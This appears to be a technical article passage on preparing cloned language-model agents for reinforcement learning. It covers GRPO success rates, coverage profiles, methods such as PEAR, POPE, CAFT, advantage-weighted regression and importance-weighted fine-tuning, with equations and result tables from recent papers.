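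All of these scoring rules come from written reasoning without tools, and traces of tool use would complicate them. Much of a command consists of file names and paths that the agent has just read in an observation, so those tokens are very likely whether or not the command was a good idea. An average over all tokens could therefore reveal little about the most important one, such as the token that determines whether a command reads a file or overwrites it.

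## What the cloned policy gives later reinforcement learning

Many projects go on to train a cloned model with reinforcement learning. For this to work well, the clone has to succeed at least occasionally on as many tasks as possible, and its attempts have to differ from each other. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, the clone with the best score before this training was not the best starting point.

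### Why GRPO needs some successes

A GRPO group that entirely fails or entirely succeeds produces no gradient. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts contains both outcomes with probability

$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G.$$

Here are the values for groups of 16.

| Success rate | Groups with any success | Groups with both outcomes | Attempts needed per useful group |
|---|---|---|---|
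| 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% | about 1,000 |
| 1% | 15% | 15% | 108 |
| 10% | 81% | 81% | 20 |
| 50% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 16 |
| 99% | 100% | 15% | 108 |

A warm start that raises the success rate from 0.1% to 10% therefore makes useful groups about fifty times as common. But an average rate can conceal tasks that the model never solves. If the success rate is 20% on half the tasks and zero on the other half, the average is still 10%, but only 49% of groups are useful and the model learns nothing directly from half of its tasks.

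Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, saw both situations with one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its success rate started near zero on WebShop, the simulated shop, and on ScienceWorld, the simulated science experiments. On WebShop, 20 steps of reinforcement learning raised the rate to 34.4%, but on ScienceWorld it stayed near zero even after extensive reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on a mixture that included expert demonstrations of ScienceWorld raised the ScienceWorld rate to 18.0%, and 150 steps of reinforcement learning then added 20 percentage points.

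Tasks with no successes are common in mathematics too. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 32 attempts at each problem in a popular training set, and the model failed every attempt on more than half of the problems.

Qu and colleagues tried a bonus for high entropy and, separately, larger updates towards rare successes. Both sharply raised the policy's entropy but hardly changed the share of hard problems it could solve. Adding about 1,000 easy problems to a training set of 256 hard ones reduced the model's success rate on the hard problems from 13.6% to 2.2% of attempts. Qu and colleagues attribute this to *ray interference*, in which updates for tasks that already earn reward hold back progress on the others.

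Another response is to discard groups in which every attempt gets the same reward. *ReToolSQL* (Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train a model to write database queries. Its program draws twelve times as many questions as it needs, generates 16 attempts at each, and fills the training batch only with groups whose rewards differ. This avoids computing gradients for the discarded groups, but the program still has to generate all the attempts. Filtering also can't help with a question that the model never answers correctly.

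### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give a formal account of what a model needs before it can improve by repeated attempts. Let $p_e(\tau)$ and $p_\theta(\tau)$ be the probabilities of a trace $\tau$ when the expert and the student act. The *coverage profile* at a budget of $N$ attempts is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\Pr_{\tau\sim p_e}\!\left[\frac{p_e(\tau)}{p_\theta(\tau)}\ge N\right].$$

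The coverage profile is the share of the expert's traces that the student is at least $N$ times less likely to produce than the expert. Despite the name, lower is better. The paper defines the profile for single responses, but it also applies to traces with tool calls because the environment's factors cancel in the ratio of the expert's probability to the student's.

Suppose the expert solves the shiny-object question in three ways.

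| Kind of trace | Expert's probability | Student's probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth image | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.2 |
| Overhead view | 0.30 | 0.01 | 30 |
| Both tools | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 1,000 |

The student assigns the rest of its probability to traces the expert never produces. Here $\mathrm{Cov}_{16}$ is 0.40, $\mathrm{Cov}_{100}$ is 0.10 and $\mathrm{Cov}_{2000}$ is zero, so a larger budget compensates for a weaker student.

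Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for *best-of-N* sampling, which draws $N$ attempts and keeps the one with the highest reward. It is necessary in the worst case but not for every task, since a student could succeed in a way the expert never would. They have no such theorem for GRPO and say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary. Coverage also helps only if the expert's data contains successes.

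Likelihood training improves coverage because each trace that a student fails to cover lowers its total log-probability. Suppose a candidate student fails to cover a share $c$ of $n$ training traces. Its log-probability on each of those traces is at least $\log N$ below the expert's, so its total shortfall on them is at least $cn\log N$. The student could offset some of this by giving the other traces more probability than the expert does. But probabilities sum to one, so no candidate's total log-probability is likely to exceed the expert's by much on data that the expert wrote. If the expert is among the candidates, a student with too many uncovered traces therefore has a lower total log-probability than the expert.

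For a finite set $\Pi$ of candidates that includes the expert, the resulting bound is, up to constant factors and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N\;\lesssim\;\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n\log N}+\frac{\log M_N+\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $M_N$ is the number of candidates left after merging those whose log-probabilities never differ by more than a constant times $\log N$. The second term allows for behaviour so rare that the training data may not contain it. Like the bound on Hellinger distance, this bound doesn't contain the length of the trace. The new result is that coverage gets easier to learn as the budget $N$ grows.

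### Why cross-entropy can mislead

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(p_e/p_\theta)$ over the expert's traces, while the coverage profile measures how often that quantity is large. Because the KL divergence and cross-entropy (the expected negative log-likelihood) are both averages, a few extreme values can dominate them.

If an expert uses an unusual command in one trace out of 1,000, a set of 500 traces has a 61% chance of containing no example of it. The maximum-likelihood student may then give the command a probability of zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite even though the student misses only 0.1% of the expert's traces.

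Sequence length also makes the KL divergence a less reliable guide to coverage, because the divergence sums over tokens. In experiments by Chen and colleagues on a graph-reasoning task, the divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to sequence length, while coverage did not get worse. The general bound $\mathrm{Cov}_N\le D_{\mathrm{KL}}/(\log N-1)$ is too weak to be useful here. With a divergence of 5 per trace, it would take about $10^{22}$ attempts to guarantee that at most 10% of the expert's traces are uncovered.

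In the same experiments, the KL divergence kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage was the better predictor of pass@N for large $N$. The checkpoint with the lowest cross-entropy was therefore not always the best one to sample from repeatedly.

Computing coverage requires the expert's probabilities, which are available only if the expert is an open model. Coverage can also look worse than it is on long traces. If a student gives each token 99% of the probability that the expert gives it, then the expert's probability for a 1,000-token trace is about 23,000 times the student's, even if the student solves the task just as often in slightly different words. Pass@k is a more direct measure for choosing a starting point because it counts successes however the model words them.

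### Better clones, worse final models

A clone with a higher pass@1 can give reinforcement learning less to learn from. Suppose one clone solves every task in 10% of attempts, while a second solves a fifth of the tasks in 90% of attempts and the rest in 0.1%. The second has a higher pass@1 (18% versus 10%) but a much lower pass@16 (21% versus 81%), and only 18% of its GRPO groups contain both successes and failures. More imitation could turn the first clone into the second by making the model use only one approach per task.

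In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of trade-off in mathematics. They fine-tuned hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, then trained them with GRPO and averaged their scores over seven benchmarks. In one set of runs with Llama 3 8B, the clone's score explained only 43% of the variation in the final score.

Repeating the data was one cause. Eight passes over the same examples produced a better clone than two passes but a visibly worse final model. But for the same amount of training, two passes over half the examples usually beat one pass over all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning. Choosing only the shortest solutions also made the clone improve faster but led to a lower final score than choosing at random. The model may have had little to learn from these solutions, since they are the closest to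 what it would already write.

With Qwen3-4B, by contrast, fine-tuning raised the initial score a great deal, but the final score fell with more fine-tuning in some runs and stayed about the same in others. How much a clone helps evidently depends on what the base model can already do.

Kang and colleagues then looked for better predictors of the final score. The table gives rank correlations with it.

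| What varied between clones | Student | pass@1 | Validation loss | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | not comparable | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | not comparable | 0.98 |

So pass@1 is informative, but pass@64 is considerably more informative. The success of validation loss doesn't contradict *The Coverage Principle*, because these comparisons are between clones of the same model trained on the same kind of data. In that setting, a sharp rise in loss on held-out examples is a sign of memorisation. Across datasets, the loss also reflects how much the held-out examples differ from the training data, so Kang and colleagues don't use it for those comparisons.

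Their results come from mathematical reasoning without tools, and they leave agents to future work. They also varied the data and the number of passes over it but kept the ordinary loss. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varied the loss. It compared 19 models on logic puzzles and found that neither pass@1 nor pass@k before reinforcement learning reliably predicted how the models would rank afterward. One loss trained the student only on tokens it already gave a high probability. For Qwen3-1.7B, this loss produced the best cloned policy but the worst model after reinforcement learning. It therefore seems safer to use pass@k to choose between checkpoints from one recipe than between different recipes.

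### PEAR: weighting tokens by what comes next

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversals to the switch from the expert's text to the student's own. Some expert tokens lead to continuations the student would almost never write, and learning those tokens may not help much when the student later acts alone. Their method, PEAR, gives such tokens less weight.

For token $t$ of a text with $T$ tokens, the weight is

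$$w_t=\gamma^{T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})}{\pi_e(y_j\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})},$$

and it multiplies the ordinary loss on that token. The product compares how likely the student and the expert are to write everything *after* the token. The discount $\gamma$ is 0.999. The ratio comes from importance sampling, a way to estimate averages under one policy from data that another policy produced.

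Suppose two tokens remain, and the expert gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 while the student gives them 0.3 and 0.4. The student's probability for this ending is 0.12 and the expert's is 0.72, so the weight would be one-sixth. Products of many ratios vary widely, so PEAR limits how much each later token can change the weight. One token can lower it by at most 8% or raise it by at most 35%. In the example, the weight would fall only to 0.85, and it would take at least 23 tokens to reach one-sixth.

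Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 base models on about 100,000 correct puzzle solutions from Qwen3-8B, then ran GRPO on a different set of puzzles. These are the final scores.

| Student | GRPO only | Ordinary fine-tuning, then GRPO | PEAR, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 2.8% | 8.4% | 13.1% |
| 1.7B | 2.8% | 13.1% | 38.3% |
| 4B | 8.0% | 49.5% | 59.8% |
| 8B | 15.0% | 53.3% | 61.7% |

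Even ordinary fine-tuning made a large difference here, although the two stages used different puzzles. PEAR added 5 to 25 points. It often gave no advantage before reinforcement learning, so a developer who judged it by the cloned policy's score at that stage might have rejected it.

The gains in mathematics were smaller for most students. PEAR raised the average single-attempt score after GRPO from 39% to 43% for the 4B model and from 35% to 41% for the 8B model. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained far more, from 14% to 39%. But after ordinary fine-tuning and GRPO, that model solved only 1% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. DeepSeek had already trained the model to reason, so this low score suggests that ordinary fine-tuning damaged it, and much of the gain probably came from avoiding that damage.

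A control experiment supports taking the continuation into account. Weighting each token by its own ratio alone changed the average mathematics score by +1, −5, −1 and −6 points for the four sizes of Qwen3, whereas PEAR raised it by 3 to 5 points. If the expert's token probabilities aren't available, PEAR can use those of another open model, which worked nearly as well on the puzzles.

PEAR could go wrong if the student never succeeds on its own. Every useful continuation is then unlikely under the student's policy, so PEAR would reduce the weight of the behaviour the student lacks. This is most likely to happen with traces of tool use, which none of these experiments included.

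### Eight wrong sums

If reinforcement learning can discover good reasoning, the cloned policy may need to learn little more than the right format. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* by corrupting the training data for OLMo-2-1B, an open base model with a billion parameters. A program inserted realistic errors, such as a wrong operator or an invented number, into worked solutions to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, and carried each error through to the final answer.

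In one experiment, clones were trained on 361 versions of the data. Before reinforcement learning with GRPO, their average pass@2 score was 43.6% when the solutions were correct and 13.8% when every solution contained an error. After GRPO, the average was about 60% at every level of corruption, and the worst version of the data lowered it by only 1.8 points. The correlation between pass@2 scores before and after GRPO was close to zero.

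They then replaced the worked solutions with three-line *form-only* traces, each containing a simple addition in the required layout. One trace gives the answer to 655 + 115 as 26.

| Fine-tuning data before GRPO | Final pass@2 |
|---|---|
| None | 35.00% |
| Correct GSM8K solutions | 60.71% |
| Eight correct form-only traces | 60.93% |
| Eight wrong form-only traces | 69.30% |

The 8-point gap between the last two rows doesn't show that wrong sums teach better than right ones. It may largely reflect chance differences between training runs, and nothing in the method explains why wrong sums would help more. The advantage of form-only data over full solutions is more consistent. Misra and colleagues tried six sizes of form-only dataset, each with correct and with wrong sums, and nearly all the clones trained on them beat every clone trained on GSM8K solutions. They suggest that longer training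 on detailed solutions narrowed the range of approaches the model tried.

Some of the failures behind the low score without fine-tuning may have been correct answers in the wrong layout, because the grader accepts only an exact format. With 32 attempts per problem, the model without fine-tuning reached 80.1%, and no other starting point was more than 10 points higher. The eight traces may mostly have shown the model how to earn rewards for answers it could already find.

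OLMo-2-1B answered about 22% of the problems correctly before any of this training. At that rate, if all problems were equally hard, about 86% of GRPO's groups of eight attempts would have contained a correct answer. The model therefore already had much of the coverage on GSM8K that Llama-3.1-8B lacked on ScienceWorld. Learning a format can't be expected to help as much when an agent doesn't know which tools to call or in what order. Training on terminal output didn't seem to teach that either. Misra and colleagues expect larger models to need even less fine-tuning, but they tested only one small model on one easy dataset.

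### Too little entropy, or too much

Learning the format alone doesn't help a model with problems it can't solve in 128 attempts. Qu and colleagues collected such problems along with human-written solutions, and first tried fine-tuning on those solutions as a warm start for reinforcement learning. Many passes made the model memorise the solutions and left its entropy too low for it to explore. Stopping early left its entropy high, but the model couldn't write reliably in either its own style or that of the human solutions.

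| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| Warm start on full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% |
| Warm start on the opening of a human solution, completed by the model | 5.1% | 24.5% | 38.1% |
| POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% |

The paper doesn't make clear whether the two warm-start scores include later reinforcement learning, but it reports that a model trained with reinforcement learning after a warm start could solve virtually no more hard problems than one trained with reinforcement learning alone.

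POPE (Privileged On-Policy Exploration) uses the human solutions as context instead of as targets. For each hard problem, it finds the shortest opening of the solution from which the model sometimes reaches the right answer. Reinforcement learning then trains on equal numbers of problems with and without this opening. The expert begins and the student finishes, which is the reverse of the order in the expert takeovers for software agents. The loss excludes the human's tokens, so the model isn't pushed to adopt the human's style.

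These results are strong evidence against warm-starting Qwen3-4B-Instruct on human solutions, but weaker evidence against warm starts in general. The model already reasons at length in its own way, while human solutions are usually much shorter and leave out the false starts. Traces from another language model would disrupt its reasoning less.

### Gains that disappear on new tasks

A warm start can also make reinforcement learning look successful on the training tasks without making the agent better at new ones. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied this with Nemotron 3 Nano 4B on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. They ran 300 steps of GRPO starting from the original model, from a model trained to imitate a stronger model's traces, and from a model trained with their own method, CAFT.

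CAFT (Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning) starts from the student's own attempts. An expert model with access to the reference solution marks each action as right or wrong. For each wrong action, the expert writes a short critique and the action the student should have taken. The wrong action stays in the context, followed by a message marking it as wrong, and the student trains on the critique and the correction.

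| Starting point | Success on new tasks before GRPO | Result of GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.8% | Lowest training reward of the two standard starts |
| Clone of the expert's traces | 53.3% | Higher training reward, but no advantage on new tasks |
| CAFT | 60.3% | About 5 points ahead of both on new tasks |

The clone's initial lead of 5.5 points on new tasks was gone by the end. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the clone had learned patterns specific to the training tasks, which GRPO then reinforced because both stages used the same tasks. That is plausible but untested. In the puzzle experiments with PEAR, the two stages used different tasks and the benefit of fine-tuning lasted. CAFT's lead also shrank, and 5 points on a 60-task test is only three tasks. The comparison also covers only one model, so it is more useful as a warning about training reward than as a measure of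 CAFT's advantage.

On WebShop, cloning the expert lowered the success rates of three students even before GRPO, from between 24% and 43% to between 15% and 19%. They had learned to keep searching, as the expert did, but not when to stop and buy something.

Warm starts also affect what a model forgets during reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues compared the Llama model warmed up on demonstrations with one that had received only the 20 steps of reinforcement learning on WebShop. The warm-up data covered WebShop, ScienceWorld and the household simulation ALFWorld, but not Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The table shows how each model's success rate in one environment changed after they trained it on another.

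| Reinforcement learning on | Test | In the warm-up data? | Without warm-up | With warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | WebShop | Yes | 34.4% → 15.0% | 38.3% → 34.0% |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8% → 10.8% | 21.9% → 17.0% |
| WebShop | Sokoban | No | 12.5% → 12.8% | 14.1% → 9.0% |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | No | 12.5% → 14.0% | 14.1% → 9.8% |

The warm-up protected performance in the environments it covered but made the model more likely to forget Sokoban, which it left out. The protection didn't depend on good demonstrations, because the WebShop and ALFWorld traces were the model's own attempts, including failures. The Sokoban losses are only about 4 to 5 points, but they suggest that a warm-up should cover more than the tasks chosen for reinforcement learning if the agent will have to do others.

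### How much to imitate, and when to stop

The right number of demonstrations depends mainly on how often the model already succeeds on the tasks planned for reinforcement learning. If it finds answers but presents them badly, a handful may be enough. If it almost never succeeds, it needs demonstrations of the missing skills, and enough of them that it can solve most tasks at least once in a group of attempts.

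A developer can measure this before paying for reinforcement learning. From $n$ attempts at a task with $c$ successes, the estimated chance that a group of $G$ contains both outcomes is

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{G}+\binom{c}{G}}{\binom{n}{G}}.$$

If 2 of 64 attempts at a task succeed, for example, a random group of 16 of them has a 44% chance of containing both successes and failures. If the average of this chance over tasks is low because the model nearly always fails, more imitation or easier tasks would help. If it is low because the model nearly always succeeds, the tasks are too easy. More computing power can replace some imitation by allowing more attempts, but no number of attempts helps if the success rate is zero.

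Kang and colleagues suggest choosing a checkpoint by discarding any clone that has both a lower score and a higher validation loss than another, then ranking the rest by pass@k at a large $k$. To predict final scores, they run reinforcement learning on a few clones and fit a line to the results. Sampling 64 or more attempts per task takes a lot of compute for agents with long traces, but their full reinforcement learning runs took up to five days each.

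Fine-tuning should stop when further passes over the traces raise pass@1 but no longer raise pass@k, particularly if the loss on held-out traces has started to rise. In the mathematics experiments this happened after a few passes, but that number should be checked before it is applied to agent traces. The check should include tasks that neither stage trains on, because the customer-service clone looked fine on its training tasks.

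Published model reports differ on how much this stage matters. DeepSeek gave R1 its cold start mainly to make the output readable, which is closer to teaching form than strategy. Kang and colleagues cite the R1 report for the view that a cold start is necessary, although DeepSeek had managed to train R1-Zero without one. They cite Meta's Llama 4 report for the opposite concern, that too much supervised fine-tuning can constrain later reinforcement learning, and say Meta alternates between the two methods. They also say Mistral found, with its Magistral models, that fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning worked better than either alone.

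*ReToolSQL*, from JPMorganChase, is a 2026 example with tools. Kakkar and colleagues first fine-tuned Gemma 4 31B on a teacher's reasoning traces, keeping only those whose database queries returned the right result. After this warm start, they ran GRPO on attempts of up to eight turns, in which the model could test its queries and inspect the database. To preserve entropy early on, they penalised the model for moving away from its starting point and gradually reduced that penalty to zero. They report that the warm start increased pass@16 on hard questions and that GRPO converted this gain into better single attempts. The final accuracy was 74.32%, compared with 73.66% for GRPO without the warm start, a difference of about ten questions out of roughly 1,500, which is small enough to be chance. Gemma 4 31B may already have been so good at writing queries that it gained little from the demonstrations.

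## Offline reinforcement learning by reweighting the traces

To collect fresh attempts for GRPO, an agent may have to run tools, websites or whole software projects thousands of times. Offline reinforcement learning instead tries to improve on a plain clone using only the recorded traces and their rewards. Its simplest methods keep the cloning loss and give each trace a weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_w(\theta)=-\sum_{\tau\in\mathcal{D}}w(\tau)\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

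Plain cloning gives every trace a weight of 1. An outcome filter keeps that weight for successes and gives failures a weight of 0, so discarding failed traces before fine-tuning is a basic form of offline reinforcement learning.

### Cloning successes as a lower bound on reward

Reinforcement learning maximises the student's expected reward, $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}[R(\tau)]$, but the traces in the file come from the expert. (The expert here is whatever policy wrote the traces, which may be an earlier version of the student.) Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each recorded trace by how much likelier it is under the student than under the expert:

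$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_e}\big[u(\tau)R(\tau)\big],\qquad u(\tau)=\frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{p_e(\tau)}.$$

The environment's factors again cancel in $u$. The equality assumes that the expert could have produced any trace the student can. Otherwise, the right-hand side leaves out the traces that only the student can produce, but it is still at most $J$ if no reward is negative.

The next step uses the inequality $u\ge1+\log u$, which holds for every positive $u$. Multiplying it by a non-negative reward and averaging over the expert's traces gives

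$$J(\theta)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_e}\big[R(\tau)\log p_\theta(\tau)\big]+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_e}\big[R(\tau)\,(1-\log p_e(\tau))\big]}_{\text{does not depend on }\theta}.$$

If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the first term is the expert's success rate times the average log-likelihood of its successful traces. Cloning those traces therefore maximises a lower bound on the student's expected reward. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) applies this argument to language models, building on earlier work on policy search for robots.

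The two sides of $u\ge1+\log u$ are equal only at $u=1$, so the bound is exact when the student gives every rewarded trace the same probability as the expert does. The gradients also match there, so if training starts from the expert's own policy, the first small update of filtered cloning matches that of reinforcement learning. The gap widens as the student's policy moves away from the expert's. Because $\log u$ goes to minus infinity as $u$ approaches zero, so does the bound if the student's probability for any kind of successful trace approaches zero, even when there is good reason to drop those traces.

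Qin and Springenberg illustrate this with two levers. The right lever always gives a reward of 1, the left lever does so half the time, and the expert picks between them at random. Two thirds of the successful traces use the right lever, so a student that clones them pulls it two thirds of the time.

| Probability of pulling the right lever | Expected reward | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (the expert) | 0.750 | 0.750 |
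| 0.67 (filtered cloning) | 0.833 | 0.792 |
| 0.90 | 0.950 | 0.642 |
| 1.00 | 1.000 | minus infinity |

Filtered cloning beats the expert but falls well short of the best policy. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that, in general, weighting by reward fits the student to a distribution proportional to $p_e(\tau)R(\tau)$. This keeps the student near the data and limits its progress until someone collects new attempts. Collecting attempts from the improved policy and filtering again would raise the odds of right to left from 2:1 to 4:1, and a third round would raise them to 8:1, but the training would no longer be offline.

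Weighting by raw reward also depends on where the reward scale starts. Adding 10 to rewards of 1 and 0 leaves the best policy unchanged, but the weights become 11 and 10, which makes training nearly the same as plain cloning.

### Advantage-weighted regression

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, derive weights that avoid this dependence on the scale's starting point. Their method looks for the policy with the highest expected advantage that stays close to the one behind the data. The restriction is there because the file says little about states the expert rarely reached. For a single state $s$, the problem is to maximise

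$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_e(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

The advantage $A(s,a)$ is the average reward after action $a$ minus the average reward from that state, both under the expert's policy. The *temperature* $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the expert. (Peng and colleagues start with a fixed limit on the divergence, and $\beta$ enters as the multiplier for that limit. In practice they simply choose a value for it.)

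The action probabilities must sum to one, which adds a second multiplier, $\lambda$. Setting the derivative for each action to zero gives

$$A(s,a)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_e(a\mid s)}+1\right)-\lambda=0,$$

and solving for the policy gives

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_e(a\mid s)\,e^{A(s,a)/\beta},$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy is the expert's own, with each action scaled up or down according to its advantage.

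A network still has to learn $\pi^*$, and fitting it by forward KL turns the problem back into cloning. The recorded actions already occur with the expert's frequencies, so it is enough to weight each one by the exponential:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[e^{A(s,a)/\beta}\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\Big].$$

This drops the factor $1/Z(s)$, which changes how much each state counts but not which action probabilities are best within it.

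Many agent traces have only one reward, at the end. For these, a simple version gives every action in trace $i$ the weight $w_i=e^{(R_i-\bar R)/\beta}$, where $\bar R$ is the mean reward over the recorded traces for the same task. Suppose a task has three traces with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 2/3, so the advantages $R_i-\bar R$ are 1/3, 1/3 and −2/3. At a temperature of $\beta=0.5$, the weights are $e^{0.67}\approx1.95$ for each success and $e^{-1.33}\approx0.26$ for the failure.

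| Temperature | Weight of each success | Weight of the failure | Failure's share of the task's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.03 | 0.94 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 1.95 | 0.26 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 28.0 | 0.001 | 0.002% |

As the temperature rises, every exponent approaches zero and every weight approaches 1, so training approaches plain cloning. As the temperature falls, the ratio of a success's weight to a failure's, $e^{1/\beta}$, grows without limit, and failures lose their influence, as they would under an outcome filter. With graded rewards, a very low temperature would keep only the best trace for each task. Low temperatures also produce very large weights, so Peng and colleagues cap the weights.

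Subtracting the mean makes a success on a hard task count more. At a temperature of 0.5, the only success in ten attempts gets a weight of 6.0, while each of nine successes in ten gets 1.2. Outcome filters tend to fill a dataset with easy tasks, and this weighting offsets that. In their experiments with simulated bodies, Peng and colleagues trained a network to predict the baseline and found that subtracting it was crucial.

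If every trace for a task failed, all the advantages are zero and all the weights are 1, so the student clones the failures at full strength. In GRPO, by contrast, such a group would have no effect. It therefore makes sense to remove these tasks before training.

Luck can also distort the weights, because the derivation uses the average reward that follows an action, but a recorded trace shows only one outcome. In the two-lever example, a student trained with weights based on single outcomes chooses the right lever at most two thirds of the time, however low the temperature, because a lucky pull of the left lever looks as good as a pull of the right one. With the true averages, a low enough temperature would make the student choose the right lever almost every time. An agent's text history seldom repeats exactly, so estimating those averages requires a separate value model.

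### Importance-weighted SFT

Qin and Springenberg go back to the lower bound and tighten it. They introduce a distribution over traces, $q$, and apply the same inequality to $p_\theta/q$ instead of $p_\theta/p_e$. For rewards of 0 and 1, this leads to the objective

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\in\mathcal{D}^+}\left[\frac{q(\tau)}{p_e(\tau)}\log p_\theta(\tau)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}^+$ contains only the successful traces. The bound is now exact when $q$ equals the student's distribution, so they make $q$ a slightly older copy of the student and refresh it during training. A trace gains weight as the student comes to favour it more than the expert did.

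In the lever example, each refresh doubles the odds of pulling the right lever rather than the left. Collecting and filtering new attempts would make the same progress, but this method needs no new attempts. The information about failures comes from the expert's probabilities in the denominator. After one round of filtered cloning, the student pulls the left lever a third of the time, while the expert pulled it half the time. That drop reflects the left lever's failures, even though the failed traces are no longer in the training set. If the expert's probabilities are unknown, the method first estimates them by cloning *all* the traces, including the failures.

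The weights are unstable, however, because small differences in the probability of each token multiply over a long trace. Qin and Springenberg therefore clip and damp the ratios, much as PEAR does. Without such limits, the student can also collapse onto a single way of acting, which is correct for the levers but would be harmful if several ways worked.

They tested the method on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with 1,000 carefully selected reasoning traces.

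| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | Importance-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 56.7% | 66.7% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 60.6% | 64.1% |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the 10-point gain amounts to three more problems solved. Most of the baseline scores come from an earlier paper rather than from new runs under the same conditions. The theory also doesn't fully cover this experiment. Qin and Springenberg had no access to the probabilities of the model that wrote the traces, so they used the untrained student's probabilities instead. The weights therefore measured how far the student had moved from its starting point, which contains no information about which kinds of trace tended to fail.

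Their experiments on simulated robots are closer to the theory. The data for three walking tasks came from an earlier reinforcement learning run and included good and bad attempts. Cloning all the traces gave an average score of 27, and cloning only the top tenth gave 60. Importance weighting, combined with repeating the higher-scoring traces, gave 67, so filtering accounts for most of the improvement. CQL, an offline method that also estimates the value of actions, reached 73. On recordings from expert policies, the weights made almost no difference.

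### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Dynamic Fine-Tuning, or DFT, puts the weights on tokens instead of traces. As described earlier, it multiplies the loss on each token by the student's own probability for that token. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, arrive at it by writing the gradient of ordinary fine-tuning as if the student had generated the text itself:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[\frac{r(y)}{p_\theta(y)}\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)\right].$$

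Here $p_\theta(y)$ is the student's probability of writing the text $y$ for the given task, and $r(y)$ is 1 if $y$ exactly matches the expert's text $y^*$ and 0 otherwise. In this form, cloning is reinforcement learning with the reward $r(y)$ divided by the student's probability of the text. Wu and colleagues argue that this division makes the gradient too large when the expert's text is unlikely, so they multiply by the probability to cancel the division.

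The algebra is right, but the formula makes the problem look worse than it is. The student produces $y^*$ with probability $p_\theta(y^*)$, so averaging over its samples cancels the division by that probability. This leaves the ordinary cloning gradient, whose magnitude with respect to the score of the expert's token is $1-p_\theta(y^*)$ and never exceeds 1. The case for DFT therefore depends more on its results than on this derivation.

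DFT's loss on a token with probability $p$ is $-\mathrm{sg}(p)\log p$, where $\mathrm{sg}$ marks a factor that training treats as a constant. Its gradient is $-\nabla p$, the same as for the loss $1-p$ that Lu and colleagues used for tool output. Suppose again that the expert took the right action in 80% of traces and the wrong one in 20%. The average of $1-p$ falls steadily as the student's probability for the right action rises, so the best value for that probability is 1, compared with 0.8 under ordinary cloning. DFT thus pushes the student towards the expert's most common choice, right or wrong, much as sampling at a low temperature does.

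Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions and averaged their scores over five benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6% | 9.8% | 18.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 6.3% | 11.0% |
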